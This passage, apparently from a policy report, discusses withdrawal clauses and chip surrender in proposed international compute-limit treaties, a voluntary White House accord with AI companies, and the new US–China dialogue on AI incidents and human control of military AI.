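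Finke allows withdrawal because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If such a country acquired enough chips, it could build a data centre in about four months, the fastest construction time so far, and members would need to be free to respond by then. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out. This is a sensible reason for an exit clause, but its wording, "extraordinary events", can cover much more. In 2002 the United States used similar wording to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted missile defences that the treaty restricted.

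The length of the notice period for withdrawal matters less than the equipment a state still has when it leaves. Finland and Poland had to order new mines when they left the landmine ban, but a state with 100,000 chips could exceed the computing limit about seven hours after its notice expired.

Scher and colleagues would prevent this by making the state give up its chips and chip-making machines first. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power doing so while it feared for its survival. The draft relies on the threat of attack, which would be least believable against the countries with the most chips. It also mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres. The White House has ordered that no company be able to disable an AI system that national-security staff rely on, so it would be very unlikely to give Beijing that power.

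### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

Neither government has agreed to any cap. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump said the companies would police themselves, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally binding and concerns company conduct, so the Pentagon needs no exemption for its own computers.

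In the same month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a broader dialogue. It is to cover the risks and benefits of what the White House calls "super intelligence", and the two countries will also set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that they have not settled which incidents count or what information they would share. The announced terms neither name military AI nor exclude it, unlike those of the UN's scientific panel.

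US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since discussed military AI, but only in spoken remarks. In November he said he expected the US and China to exchange advice on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Human approval of the last step would probably satisfy it, as with the Lima statement on nuclear launch.

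The incident channel could easily miss military laboratories. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. A rule written for companies would not require a defence ministry that trains its own model to report anything. Scher and colleagues propose a later step that would cover such a ministry. Every year, Washington and Beijing would tell each other in confidence what their most consequential AI systems are for and where they run.
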